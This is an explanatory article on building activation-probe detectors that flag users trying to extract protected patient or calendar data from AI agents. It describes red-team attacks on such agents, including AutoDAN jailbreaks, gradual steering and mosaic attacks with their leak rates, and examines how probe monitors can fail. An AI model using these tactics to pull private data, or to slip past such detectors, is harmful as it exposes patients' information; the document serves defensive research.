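# Detecting privacy-violating intent from the internal activations of conversational AI agents

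## Private information in conversational agents, and how a model's activations can be read

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language and can also do tasks for them, such as looking up a record or filling in a form. Its replies come from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The agent often needs access to private information, such as medical files, calendars and company records. Some users try to get information they should not have, and they can ask repeatedly, so researchers build detectors to flag them. Many detectors read the words of the conversation. Others read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes those words. A detector that reads activations can be as simple as a weighted sum compared with a threshold.

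*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) introduced a scenario to test how easily AI agents leak private information. A hospital's AI agent handles insurance claims and has access to a patient's whole file. A human insurance representative starts a conversation with it to settle the claim for the patient's latest hospital visit. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) later used this scenario to test a detector that reads activations. In that version, the representative may learn the patient's name, age and gender, the policy details, the most recent hospital visit, the current conditions and whatever the bill requires. Everything else is off limits, which would include an episode of depression ten years ago or a mother's heart disease.

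Software already holds conversations of roughly this sort. SuperDial, whose AI agents phone insurers for healthcare providers, claims more than ten million such calls in a press release carried by Business News This Week. That figure is the company's own count and doesn't measure leaks. Das and colleagues tested for leaks by having an LLM try to extract information that other agents had been instructed to protect. In the worst configuration, it succeeded in 75% of conversations.

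US law draws a line much like the one in the scenario. Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main federal statute on health information, a hospital must generally limit disclosures to the minimum needed for their purpose. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says in its guidance *Minimum Necessary Requirement* that this limit does not apply when a healthcare provider requests the information for treatment. A cardiologist treating the patient can therefore have the entire file, which the insurance agent can't.

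### When a disclosure is improper

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, fits this kind of case well. She used it to argue against public surveillance in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated it in general form in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy, so a patient loses no privacy when information reaches the right person on the right terms. The norms of the setting determine what is appropriate, and a complete norm specifies five parameters.

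| Parameter | In the insurance case | A change that could make the flow improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the hospital, through its agent | the patient's employer passes on the same facts |
| Recipient | the insurance agent | a marketing company |
| Subject (whom the information concerns) | the patient | the patient's sister |
| Information type | the latest hospital visit | the family's medical history |
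| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | only what the claim requires | for sale to anyone who pays |

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, confidentiality, legal obligation and sale. Nissenbaum illustrates it with video cameras in public places. Passers-by can see each other, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. The camera therefore changes the terms on which "public" information flows, even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by could have seen the same people.

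She insists that an analyst fill in all five values, because people read an incomplete description in different ways. She allows shortcuts in closed settings, such as a hospital's access-control system, one of her examples, where the roles and kinds of record are limited. Das and Fioretto take this kind of shortcut with their privacy directive, a rule that specifies whether a given role may have each item in the file.

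One objection to this is that a rule can be lawful, or be the operator's own, and still get the norm wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and may still violate the stranger's privacy. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight had replaced its definition of privacy with a narrower one, such as preventing leaks, sharing as little as possible or complying with a statute. They add that these departures do not make the earlier work obsolete. Their review predates *NeuroFilter*, but the objection applies there too. A detector built around the insurance directive can at best predict breaches of that directive. If an older diagnosis were relevant to the claim but the directive forbade asking about it, a perfect detector would flag the insurance agent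 for asking a fair question.

Even if the directive is taken as given, searching the text for strings that look private, such as names of diseases, policy numbers and dates of birth, does not work as a way to enforce it. In the insurance case, the search would flag the diagnosis from last week's visit, which the insurance agent is supposed to receive. It would also miss replies that reveal a forbidden item without naming it, which Das and colleagues call implicit leakage. In their example, an agent mentions repeated psychotherapy sessions and a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant. Any informed reader will conclude that the patient has depression, although the word never appears.

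String search works even less well in their second scenario. An agent arranges a job interview using somebody's calendar, and the interviewer is allowed to learn which slots are free but nothing about the others. A phrase like "Tuesday at three" contains no sensitive-looking string. A detector that has to act before the agent replies has even less to search, because the user is asking for private information they don't have, so their message usually doesn't contain it.

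### Three kinds of attempt

The simplest attempt is a single direct message, so any evidence of bad intent is in that message. The insurance agent asks for the patient's psychiatric history, perhaps using a pretext or a trick instruction to get past the other agent's instructions (called a jailbreak).

Gradual steering takes several turns, each made up of one message and its reply. In an attack that Das and colleagues report, the attacker first brings up risk factors and then asks about hereditary markers, and the agent reveals that a maternal relative died of a heart attack. A claims handler might ask either question. The attacker is also a language model, and it revises its plan after every answer.

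In a mosaic attack, the user splits the forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers. Someone after the patient's psychiatric history might ask which drugs the pharmacy supplied, then how often the patient came in, then which department sent the bills. Das and Fioretto note that a mosaic attacker plans all the questions beforehand and needs an answer to every one, whereas a steering attacker adapts and may need the agent to slip only once.

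In all of these, the detector's target is what Das and Fioretto call privacy-violating intent, meaning the user is seeking an item the directive forbids for their role. This doesn't depend on whether the agent discloses the item, so a user who asks for the psychiatric history and is refused still counts as adversarial. "Intent" therefore describes the request, not the user's state of mind.

### From text to activations

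A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. For these detectors, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. In Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the open model used for most of Das and Fioretto's results, that vector has 5,120 entries.

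Attention in these models lets a token's activation draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token of the user's message is therefore a good place to look, because its activation can carry information from all the earlier input, including the operator's instructions, the patient's file and the previous turns. Das and Fioretto read the activation at this token by default. This activation is also available before the agent starts its reply, so a detector can still stop the reply.

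The model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough reader could work out from the text anything a detector finds in them. Reading the activations is attractive because the model may already have done the hard work of relating the request to the role, the file and the rules, and a detector can pick up the result with little computation.

Even if a model's activations indicate that a disclosure would be improper, the model may still make it, so the agent needs a detector. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, found that a simple classifier could separate proper from improper flows of information almost perfectly in the activations of four models, on examples they had generated from templates. Yet one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked private information in 24.1% of 270 scenarios from ConfAIde, a benchmark about keeping confidences among several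 people. It seems clear that there is a gap between what the activations encode and how the model replies, but its size is uncertain because the two results come from different test sets.

### Linear probes and text-level classifiers

The classifier in question is usually a linear probe. It has one weight $w_i$ for each entry $a_i$ of the activation, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products:

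$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_da_d$$

If the score $s$ reaches a threshold, the probe flags the message. Suppose activations had three entries, the weights were 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and the threshold was 2. A message with the activation (4, −1, 5) scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the probe flags it. A message with the activation (2, 1, 0) scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the probe does not flag it. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of entries. A fitting procedure chooses the weights from examples labelled as adversarial or benign.

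Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per vector entry, and the weights form an arrow in that space, called the probe's direction. The score measures how far along the arrow a point lies. The threshold marks a flat boundary at right angles to the arrow, with flagged points on one side and the rest on the other.

The alternative is a text-level classifier, which reads only the words of the conversation. Some take little compute, such as a model that counts words and gives each a weight, so that "psychiatric" might push the score up and "invoice" push it down. A guard model, which is a second language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, takes much more. Das and Fioretto compare their probes with Meta's Llama Guard 4, a guard model that has 12 billion parameters and includes privacy among its hazard categories. A guard model can take context into account,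 and they gave Llama Guard 4 the directive as well as the conversation, but it has no access to the agent's activations.

Guard models and word counters are both useful baselines for a probe. If a guard model does as well as the probe, the case for the probe depends on whether it takes less compute to run. It is a more serious problem if a word counter does as well, because the probe may have learned only the vocabulary the researchers used in their attacks.

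### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores each turn of a conversation, and the highest of these is the conversation's score. Four adversarial conversations score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five benign ones score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector misses one of the four adversarial conversations, so the bypass rate is 25%. It flags one of the five benign conversations, so the false positive rate is 20%.

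No threshold brings both the false positive rate and the bypass rate to zero, because the weakest attack scores below two of the benign conversations. At a threshold of 2.5, the detector catches every attack, but the false positive rate rises to 40%. At 5.5, there are no false positives, but the bypass rate stays at 25%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign conversation. Pairing each of the 4 attacks in this example with each of the 5 benign conversations gives 20 pairs. The attacks that scored 9, 7 and 6 are above all five benign conversations, which makes 15 pairs, and the attack that scored 3 is above three of them. The attack therefore scores higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing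 would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The meaning of a published rate depends on what it counts. A false positive rate of 1% per message gives a twenty-message conversation an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The bypass rate can be higher than the leak rate, because the agent may refuse an attack that the detector misses. It can also be lower, because an attack that the detector flags on turn ten counts as caught even if the agent gave away the secret on turn six. Das and Fioretto therefore also ask whether the flag came before the leak.

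### Do concepts lie along directions?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond approximately to directions in a model's activation space. It is the usual reason for hoping that one weighted sum of activations can detect something as complicated as seeking an item that a rule forbids for one's role. Das and Fioretto explicitly build on this hypothesis, citing theoretical and experimental work by Elhage and colleagues (2022) and Park and colleagues (2024). A related idea, superposition, is that a model fits in many concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly.

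This is an empirical hypothesis about "many" concepts, so it may not hold for any particular one. A probe that fits its training data is very weak evidence for it. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 5,121 points under any labelling, even a random one, except in unusual arrangements of the points. A probe trained on a few hundred conversations can therefore fit them perfectly even if its direction is unrelated to the concept. Only testing the probe on conversations it was not trained on can show that the direction is related to the concept.

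Wang and colleagues conclude that a single direction cannot capture contextual privacy. They took 500 matched pairs of proper and improper information flows, computed the difference in activation within each pair, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. On scenarios from ConfAIde, that direction gave an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Three such directions together gave 0.77, and adding more did not help.

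That claim seems too strong, because the paper's own linear probe, trained on the same kind of generated examples, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfamiliar scenarios in ConfAIde, and a linear probe at a given layer uses a single direction. The direction that failed was the one of greatest variation, which need not be the one that best separates proper from improper flows. The probe's score is decent support for a usable direction, though it is well below the near-perfect scores on the template examples. The paper's labels also record whether a flow is proper, while a detector in the insurance case has to predict something slightly different, what the user intends.

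## Defining privacy-violating intent and building the training data

A probe learns from labelled examples, so somebody has to decide exactly which messages and conversations count as adversarial. Das and Fioretto begin with the file the agent can read, which they treat as a list of attributes and their values. "Diagnosis" is an attribute, for example, and "cancer" is its value. The privacy directive is then a function $\psi$ of an attribute $a$ and a user's role $\rho$:

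$$\psi(a,\rho)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if disclosing } a \text{ to role } \rho \text{ is appropriate}\\ 0 & \text{if it is inappropriate}\end{cases}$$

For the insurance agent, $\psi$ is 1 for the latest hospital visit and 0 for the family's medical history. For the treating doctor, it can be 1 for both. The AI agent violates the directive if it reveals an attribute's value to a user when $\psi$ is 0 for that attribute and the user's role.

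This rule has only two inputs, while Nissenbaum's norms have five. If the patient consents to the insurer seeing her psychiatric record, the transmission principle changes. But $\psi$ has no input for consent, so the operator would have to rewrite the rule. Das and Fioretto also assume that the agent knows the user's role or can infer it. An insurance employee who passes as the patient's doctor would get the doctor's permissions, so a separate system has to detect the impersonation.

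The detector is an input filter. After each user message, it takes the activations from every turn so far and outputs 1 to flag the conversation or 0 to let it continue. Let $t_{\text{leak}}$ be the turn on which the agent first leaks a forbidden value, or infinity if it never does. In an adversarial conversation, the filter should raise its first flag, at turn $t^*$, as early as it can and no later than the leak:

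$$t^* \le t_{\text{leak}}$$

The filter runs before the agent replies, so flagging the leaking turn is still in time to prevent the leak. In a mosaic attack, the attacker needs every answer, so the filter can flag the conversation as late as the last turn. Das and Fioretto also require that the filter never flag a benign conversation. They assume the attacker can send any text and read the replies, but cannot see the activations, the agent's instructions or the file.

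### Labelling intent instead of leakage

In this notation, a conversation is adversarial if the user seeks an attribute for which $\psi$ is 0. Das and Fioretto label conversations by this intent rather than by whether the agent leaked. Their choice is reasonable, mostly because leaks make awkward labels, even though leaks are the harm the operator wants to prevent.

A leak depends on the agent as much as on the user. One model may refuse a question that another answers with a patient's history, so a detector trained on leaks would partly learn which requests one particular model fails to refuse. Leaks can also be scarce. For the first version of *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto tested the multi-turn probes on six attacks per scenario. The earliest leak came on turn 4 in the insurance scenario and on turn 15 in the scheduling scenario, and some attacks never produced one. Labelling by leakage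 would mark those failed attacks as benign.

It is also hard to tell when a leak has happened. Das and colleagues used a separate language model as an auditor, which was given the secret and monitored the conversation. In attacks on the family history, the auditor caught 13 leaks with one type of attacker and 15 with another. It raised no false alarms, but human annotators found one missed leak in each set of 20 conversations. In attacks on confidential meetings, it detected leaks two to three turns late on average.

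Implicit leaks are harder to identify. Das and colleagues had the attacker guess the secret 20 times from resampled versions of the conversation, and counted a leak if enough of the guesses were correct (90% for their main result). Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because an attacker can learn a lot without reaching it. In some conversations that never counted as leaks, the attacker's probability for the correct mental health condition rose by about 0.9 at some point. The attacker also diagnosed a mental health condition in every patient who had none.

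An intent label avoids these problems, because a researcher who tells a language model to write an attack on the family history already knows the label.

One drawback of this choice is that an intent detector isn't required to catch leaks that nobody sought, such as an agent volunteering to an honest claims handler that the mother has heart disease. Such leaks seem rare in these two scenarios. When Das and colleagues tested the agent with cooperative users, it typically finished the task within two to five turns and leaked nothing, although it refused too much in two of the scheduling conversations.

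A second cost is that the detector should flag requests the agent would have refused anyway. The operator gains little from those flags.

In multi-turn attacks, the label covers the whole conversation, so if an attacker starts with an ordinary question about the claim, a flag on that turn counts as a correct early detection. If an honest user could have sent the same message, the detector can't have found a forbidden request in it. It may instead have picked up a pattern specific to the program that generated the attacks.

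### CMPL and its leak rates

The insurance and scheduling scenarios come from CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage), a framework by Das and colleagues. The agent receives a task, a person's file or calendar, and a line for each attribute specifying whether it may disclose that attribute. It keeps the five latest exchanges word for word and summarises the older ones. The attacker first plans what to try next, then turns the plan into a polite message. One type of attacker works through a list of three to six sub-goals, while a "reactive" type picks only its next tactic. The conversation ends when the agent completes the task, when the auditor reports a leak or after 100 turns.

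Das and colleagues compared these attackers with two earlier ones. The first sends single messages with no memory of previous attempts, and they gave it as many attempts as the other attackers had turns. The second holds a multi-turn conversation. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 people's files or calendars.

| What the attacker wanted | Sub-goals attacker | Reactive attacker | Earlier single-message attacker | Earlier multi-turn attacker |
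|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 65% | 75% | 15% | 55% |
| Confidential meetings | 35% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Other job interviews | 55% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Mental health conditions (including correct inferences) | 70% | 60% | not given | not given |

The two figures for confidential meetings may be swapped. In their evaluation of the auditor, Das and colleagues count nine leaks for the sub-goals attacker and seven for the reactive one, which would be 45% and 35%.

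Each figure comes from only 20 conversations, so small differences mean little. The 75% figure, for example, is 15 leaks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. The zeros are more informative, because an agent that leaked nothing in response to 100 single messages about somebody's calendar still leaked in about half of the longer conversations. A detector for these agents therefore needs multi-turn training examples.

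The sub-goals attacker also succeeded more often when it used a larger model. With the agent fixed at Qwen 2.5 32B, it obtained the family history in 55% of conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model, 65% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 90% with a 70-billion-parameter model. That 90% is higher than the 75% maximum that Das and colleagues give in their introduction.

### Sixteen thousand items from eighty prompts

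CMPL supplies 200 files for the insurance scenario and 200 calendars for the scheduling scenario. For the single-message probes, Das and Fioretto wrote prompts to accompany them using AutoDAN, a method for generating jailbreaks. AutoDAN starts from simple attack prompts and repeatedly recombines and rewrites them, keeping the versions that score best. In the full method, prompts score higher when they read naturally and make the target model more likely to comply. Computing this score requires access to the model's internals, which the assumed attacker doesn't have, so the test attacks are stronger than the threat model requires.

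In the insurance scenario, ten malicious prompts target each of four forbidden attributes. Adding 40 benign prompts and pairing all 80 with each of the 200 files gives 16,000 items. The scheduling set is built the same way, with ten forbidden attributes.

Das and Fioretto used PrivacyLens for more varied contexts. Shao and colleagues published this benchmark in 2024 to test whether language models follow privacy norms when they act. It has 493 vignettes, each a short description of a situation. Das and Fioretto had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts, in styles ranging from blunt commands to role-play and fill-in-the-blank, and paired each prompt with every vignette. They used PrivacyLens only to train and test probes, not to measure leak rates, which come from CMPL.

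| Single-message set | Malicious prompts | Benign prompts | Contexts | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMPL insurance | 40 | 40 | 200 files | 16,000 |
| CMPL scheduling | 100 | 100 | 200 calendars | 40,000 |
| PrivacyLens | 100 | 100 | 493 vignettes | 98,600 |

In the abstract of the first version, Das and Fioretto described evaluating more than 150,000 interactions. These three sets contain 154,600 of those interactions, built from 480 distinct prompts.

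The benign prompts matter as much as the malicious ones. If every attack were an elaborately worded jailbreak and every benign prompt a plain question, a probe could succeed by detecting elaborate wording. In the first version of their paper, Das and Fioretto described the benign CMPL prompts only as task-relevant, or irrelevant but harmless. In the third, they add that they used AutoDAN to write benign prompts that match the malicious ones in style but ask for permitted attributes, which is a real improvement if the matching worked.

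Messages matched in style still differ in subject matter. Every user in the insurance set is an insurance agent, so the role in $\psi(a,\rho)$ never changes. The messages that seek an attribute forbidden for this role are therefore the same ones that ask about any of these four attributes. To separate the two descriptions, the set would need a case like a doctor asking for the family history with permission, and it has none.

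In the CMPL scenarios, the agent's safety instructions contain the directive. Das and Fioretto ran the PrivacyLens experiments without any safety instructions, however, so the model apparently had no stated rule to compare the request with.

### Whether the test prompts were new

Das and Fioretto train on 70% of the single-message items and test on the other 30%. They report that no prompt-profile pair appears in both parts, but the same prompt could still appear in both with different patients' files.

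Their description fits two ways of splitting the insurance set. If they shuffled the 16,000 pairs and then split them, each prompt would have about 140 of its 200 copies in training and 60 in testing. The chance of any given prompt being absent from training would be $0.3^{200}$, which is practically zero, so the probe would already have been trained on every test prompt. It could reach a perfect score by recognising 40 malicious prompts, which is easy for a linear probe with thousands of weights. The test would show that the probe works on new patients but give almost no evidence about whether it works on new requests.

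If Das and Fioretto instead held out 30% of the prompts, the test would cover 24 new prompts, 12 of them malicious. That would be a much better test, though a small one. The published description is unclear about which split they used, but readers could check this in the code they link to.

In the first version, Das and Fioretto say they generated separate training and test prompts for PrivacyLens, with 50 malicious and 50 benign prompts in each set. The near-perfect accuracy on PrivacyLens is therefore better evidence that a probe can handle new wording than the same accuracy on the CMPL sets. In the third version, they give a 70:30 split for all the single-message data, so it's unclear whether they kept the separately generated sets.

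### How much twenty attacks can show

Suppose a detector misses a fraction $p$ of all attacks of some kind. The chance that it catches $n$ randomly chosen ones without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attacks tested, none missed | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
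| 12 | 22.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |

The row for 12 applies to the insurance prompts if Das and Fioretto held out some prompts for testing, and the row for 50 applies to PrivacyLens with separate test prompts. Pairing each prompt with hundreds of files barely helps, because the files don't add new ways of asking. Even these bounds may be too low, since AutoDAN derives its prompts from a few starting ones and the results may resemble each other.

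For the multi-turn probes, the natural unit is the conversation. In the first version, Das and Fioretto had 20 attacks per scenario and tested on six. In the third, they report 80 conversations of 20 turns for the insurance scenario, 1,600 turns in all, and use half for training. The 80 consist of 40 attacks, which they generated with GPT-4o mini, and 40 benign conversations. The test half therefore contains 20 attacks, and catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 13.9%. (Another version of the same passage gives a total of 800 turns, which would fit only 40 conversations and ten test attacks.)

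For a single trained probe, the evidence supports a count of 20 attacks. The case for the 7.2% figure is that Das and Fioretto also repeated the split ten times for two of the models and report that the probes caught every attack each time. Nearly every one of the 40 attacks would have landed in a test half at least once. But each split trains a different probe, so the result is evidence about the training method more than about any particular detector. The very small p-values they report for these experiments make random guessing implausible, but they don't rule out a detector that misses one attack in ten.

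The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The test half has only 20 benign conversations, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate as high as 13.9%. That rate would be a serious problem for a hospital whose callers are nearly all honest.

These benign conversations may also be somewhat unnatural, since they last 20 turns, while cooperative users in CMPL finished within two to five. Presumably they continue long after the claim is settled, and a detector might distinguish them from attacks by their aimlessness. This is less of a concern for the early turns.

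The largest multi-turn set is Fractured SORRY-Bench, a collection of mosaic attacks. Das and Fioretto use 450 attacks and 450 benign conversations from it and hold out 40% for testing, including 180 attacks. That is enough to estimate an error rate fairly well, but the set isn't about privacy. Its attackers seek things like hate speech, criminal advice and explicit content, and the agent's instructions contain no directive about anyone's personal information. Das and Fioretto therefore don't test a mosaic attack on a patient's file.

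## Training a linear probe to flag a single message

Each training example is the agent's full input, which in the insurance set contains the safety instructions with the directive, one patient's file and one message from the insurance agent. Das and Fioretto run each input through the model once and store the residual-stream activation at the last token after every layer. They then fit a separate probe to each layer's activations, labelled 1 for adversarial and 0 for benign.

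### Fitting the weights and running the probe

The fitting method is logistic regression. It adds a constant $b$, called the bias, to the weighted sum and converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting means finding the weights and bias that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b)=-\sum_{(a,y)}\Big[y\log\sigma(w\cdot a+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot a+b)\big)\Big]$$

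Each item adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to its correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot.

Suppose that partway through fitting, a three-entry probe has weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and a bias of −1. A message with the activation (3, 1, 2) has a weighted sum of 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.5. Adding the bias gives 1.5, whose sigmoid is about 0.82. The message adds 0.20 to the loss if it is adversarial and 1.70 if it is benign. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is $(\sigma-y)\,a$, which for an adversarial message is −0.18 × (3, 1, 2). Reducing this message's loss therefore means raising all three weights, the first one most. The fitting procedure balances such adjustments over the whole training set until the total loss stops falling.

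At run time, the system stops generation and returns a refusal if the score $w\cdot a$ reaches the threshold $\tau$. The bias drops out of the score because it is the same for every message and can be part of the threshold. Flagging every message with a probability of at least $q$ is the same as setting

$$\tau=\log\frac{q}{1-q}-b$$

If the weights and bias above were the final ones, a cut-off of 50% would give a threshold of 1, and the agent would refuse the message that scored 2.5. A cut-off of 90% would raise the threshold to about 3.2, and the agent would answer the message.

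Das and Fioretto choose the threshold by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. A 70% training share of the insurance set is 11,200 items, so each round fits on 8,960 and tests on 2,240. They also use validation to choose the layer. If copies of the same prompt with different patients' files appear in several parts, the doubts about their train-test split apply to cross-validation too.

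*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more careful way to build a probe that detects harmful prompts. The method groups exact and near duplicates before splitting the data, and keeps all variants of a prompt in the same split. It then sets the threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of benign validation messages. An operator might prefer this kind of threshold because it is set from a tolerable false-alarm rate, although 5% would be too high for most hospitals.

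### Regularisation and class balance

With thousands of weights, a flat boundary can easily separate the training data perfectly. The loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights and bias together always makes the correct predictions more confident and lowers the loss. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights and shrinks them all, while an L1 penalty grows with the sum of their absolute values and tends to set many of them to zero.

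The loss that Das and Fioretto print has no penalty, but they used the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, which include an L2 penalty. Scikit-learn adds this penalty to a loss summed over all items, so pairing each prompt with 200 files makes the penalty relatively weaker, even though it adds no new wording.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) also used the default strength for their linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tried ten settings for each probing method and chose between them using validation data. Choosing the strength this way is safer because the best value depends on the amount of data and the scale of the activations.

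Das and Fioretto also use balanced class weights, which rescale the loss so that the adversarial and benign classes count equally. This makes almost no difference here because their single-message sets are already half adversarial. The weighting would matter for a hospital with thousands of benign messages on record and only a few confirmed attacks.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied training with few positive examples, using spam emails and a benchmark of dishonest answers from language models. They compared training on all the available negatives with training on only as many negatives as positives. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for their five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was less than 0.01. An operator with very few known attacks therefore seems better off keeping all its benign messages than discarding some to balance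 the classes.

They also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam. Doubling the positive examples with generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but performance fell when they used generated spam to multiply the positives by ten or twenty. They suggest that the probes were starting to fit the style of the generated text. This is a reason to be cautious about Das and Fioretto's training sets, in which automated generators produced all the malicious prompts.

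### Which token to read

Like Das and Fioretto, Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token.

However, a probe at the end of a text can pick up on how the text ends. In one of their datasets, the probe has to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. They found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran their logistic regression probe on other text, it was most active on punctuation.

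Chat models reduce this problem because their input format puts fixed markers after the user's message. A probe that reads the activation at one of these markers uses the same token for every message, although the activation can still reflect the punctuation before it. Das and Fioretto specify the last token of the prompt but don't say whether the prompt includes the markers.

In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared several token positions for detecting harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, but the marker that closes the user's turn did about as well. This is fairly good support for reading a single token at the end of the message.

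Pooling combines information from several tokens, and the simplest version scores every token and takes the mean. Suppose 20 tokens of a malicious request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 1.2 for an input of 100 tokens but −0.98 for an input of 10,000, so the same request no longer stands out in the longer input. Taking the maximum instead gives 10 in both cases.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes they trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and they got better results by replacing its weighted average with a maximum at run time.

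When a probe uses the maximum token score, a single word can trigger a flag. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes that depend on a few high-scoring tokens flag harmless questions containing technical terms from biology or chemistry. They instead averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averaged the eight highest windows, so that an isolated spike counted for less. During training, they also penalised uneven scores within benign conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, their probe's detection rate was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes.

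In the insurance case, pooling over the whole input would include the patient's file, which contains medical terms even when the message is honest. So reading only the end of the input seems reasonable here, though it is less clear that this would still work if the file or the message were much longer than those in training.

### Layer depth and the single-message results

Das and Fioretto tested single-message probes on three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

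| Test set | Accuracy on all three models |
|---|---|
| CMPL insurance | at or close to 100% at all but the first few layers |
| CMPL scheduling | 100% at several layers |
| PrivacyLens | 100% at several layers |

These are excellent results. Das and Fioretto point out that test loss fell along with training loss, with no sign of overfitting. But a test set that repeated the training prompts could have produced the same accuracy and falling loss.

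Poor results at the first few layers are expected, because a fixed marker has the same activation in every prompt until attention brings in information from other tokens. Before then, a probe that reads the marker can't beat guessing. After a few layers, the activation carries enough information about the message to separate the two groups.

Other researchers usually read activations from a layer near the middle. Kramár et al. did so for Gemini. Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. got their best results from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. He et al. avoided choosing a layer by joining the activations from all layers into one vector.

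He and colleagues also found that the separate outputs of the attention steps or the small networks worked better than the residual stream. Das and Fioretto still use the residual stream because GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different tokens pass through different small networks called experts. Every token has a residual-stream activation, regardless of which experts process it.

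When dozens of layers have perfect accuracy, cross-validation on accuracy can't identify the best one. In one experiment on mosaic attacks, Das and Fioretto broke the tie by choosing the latest layer among those with the highest training accuracy.

Das and Fioretto have some evidence that seems to favour late layers. The difference between the scores of malicious and benign prompts generally grows with depth, apart from spikes at some intermediate layers. They conclude that probes on later layers are more confident because those layers capture more nuanced meaning.

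This conclusion doesn't follow from the difference alone. The residual stream is a running total, so its entries tend to grow with depth, and larger activations can produce larger scores without separating the groups any better. The L2 penalty adds to this effect. If all the activations double, weights half as large give the same scores at a quarter of the penalty, so the best fit will have somewhat larger scores.

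Suppose the scores for malicious and benign messages average 4 and −4 at an early layer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At a late layer, they average 40 and −40, with a standard deviation of 20. The difference between the averages is ten times larger at the late layer, but it equals only four standard deviations there, compared with eight at the early layer, so the early layer separates the groups better. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation would give a fairer comparison between layers.

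### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Das and Fioretto compare their probes with another way of finding a direction, which uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that converts an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $c$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry $c_j$ is the strength of one "feature", and each feature has its own direction $d_j$ in activation space. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

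$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features at zero, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to a concept people can recognise.

SAE training needs no labels, so finding the direction for privacy-violating intent takes a second step. Das and Fioretto calculate the average strength of each feature on adversarial and on benign prompts, and use the differences as weights:

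$$w_{\text{SAE}}=\sum_j\left(\bar{c}_j^{\,\text{adv}}-\bar{c}_j^{\,\text{ben}}\right)d_j$$

From there on the method works like a linear probe on the original activation.

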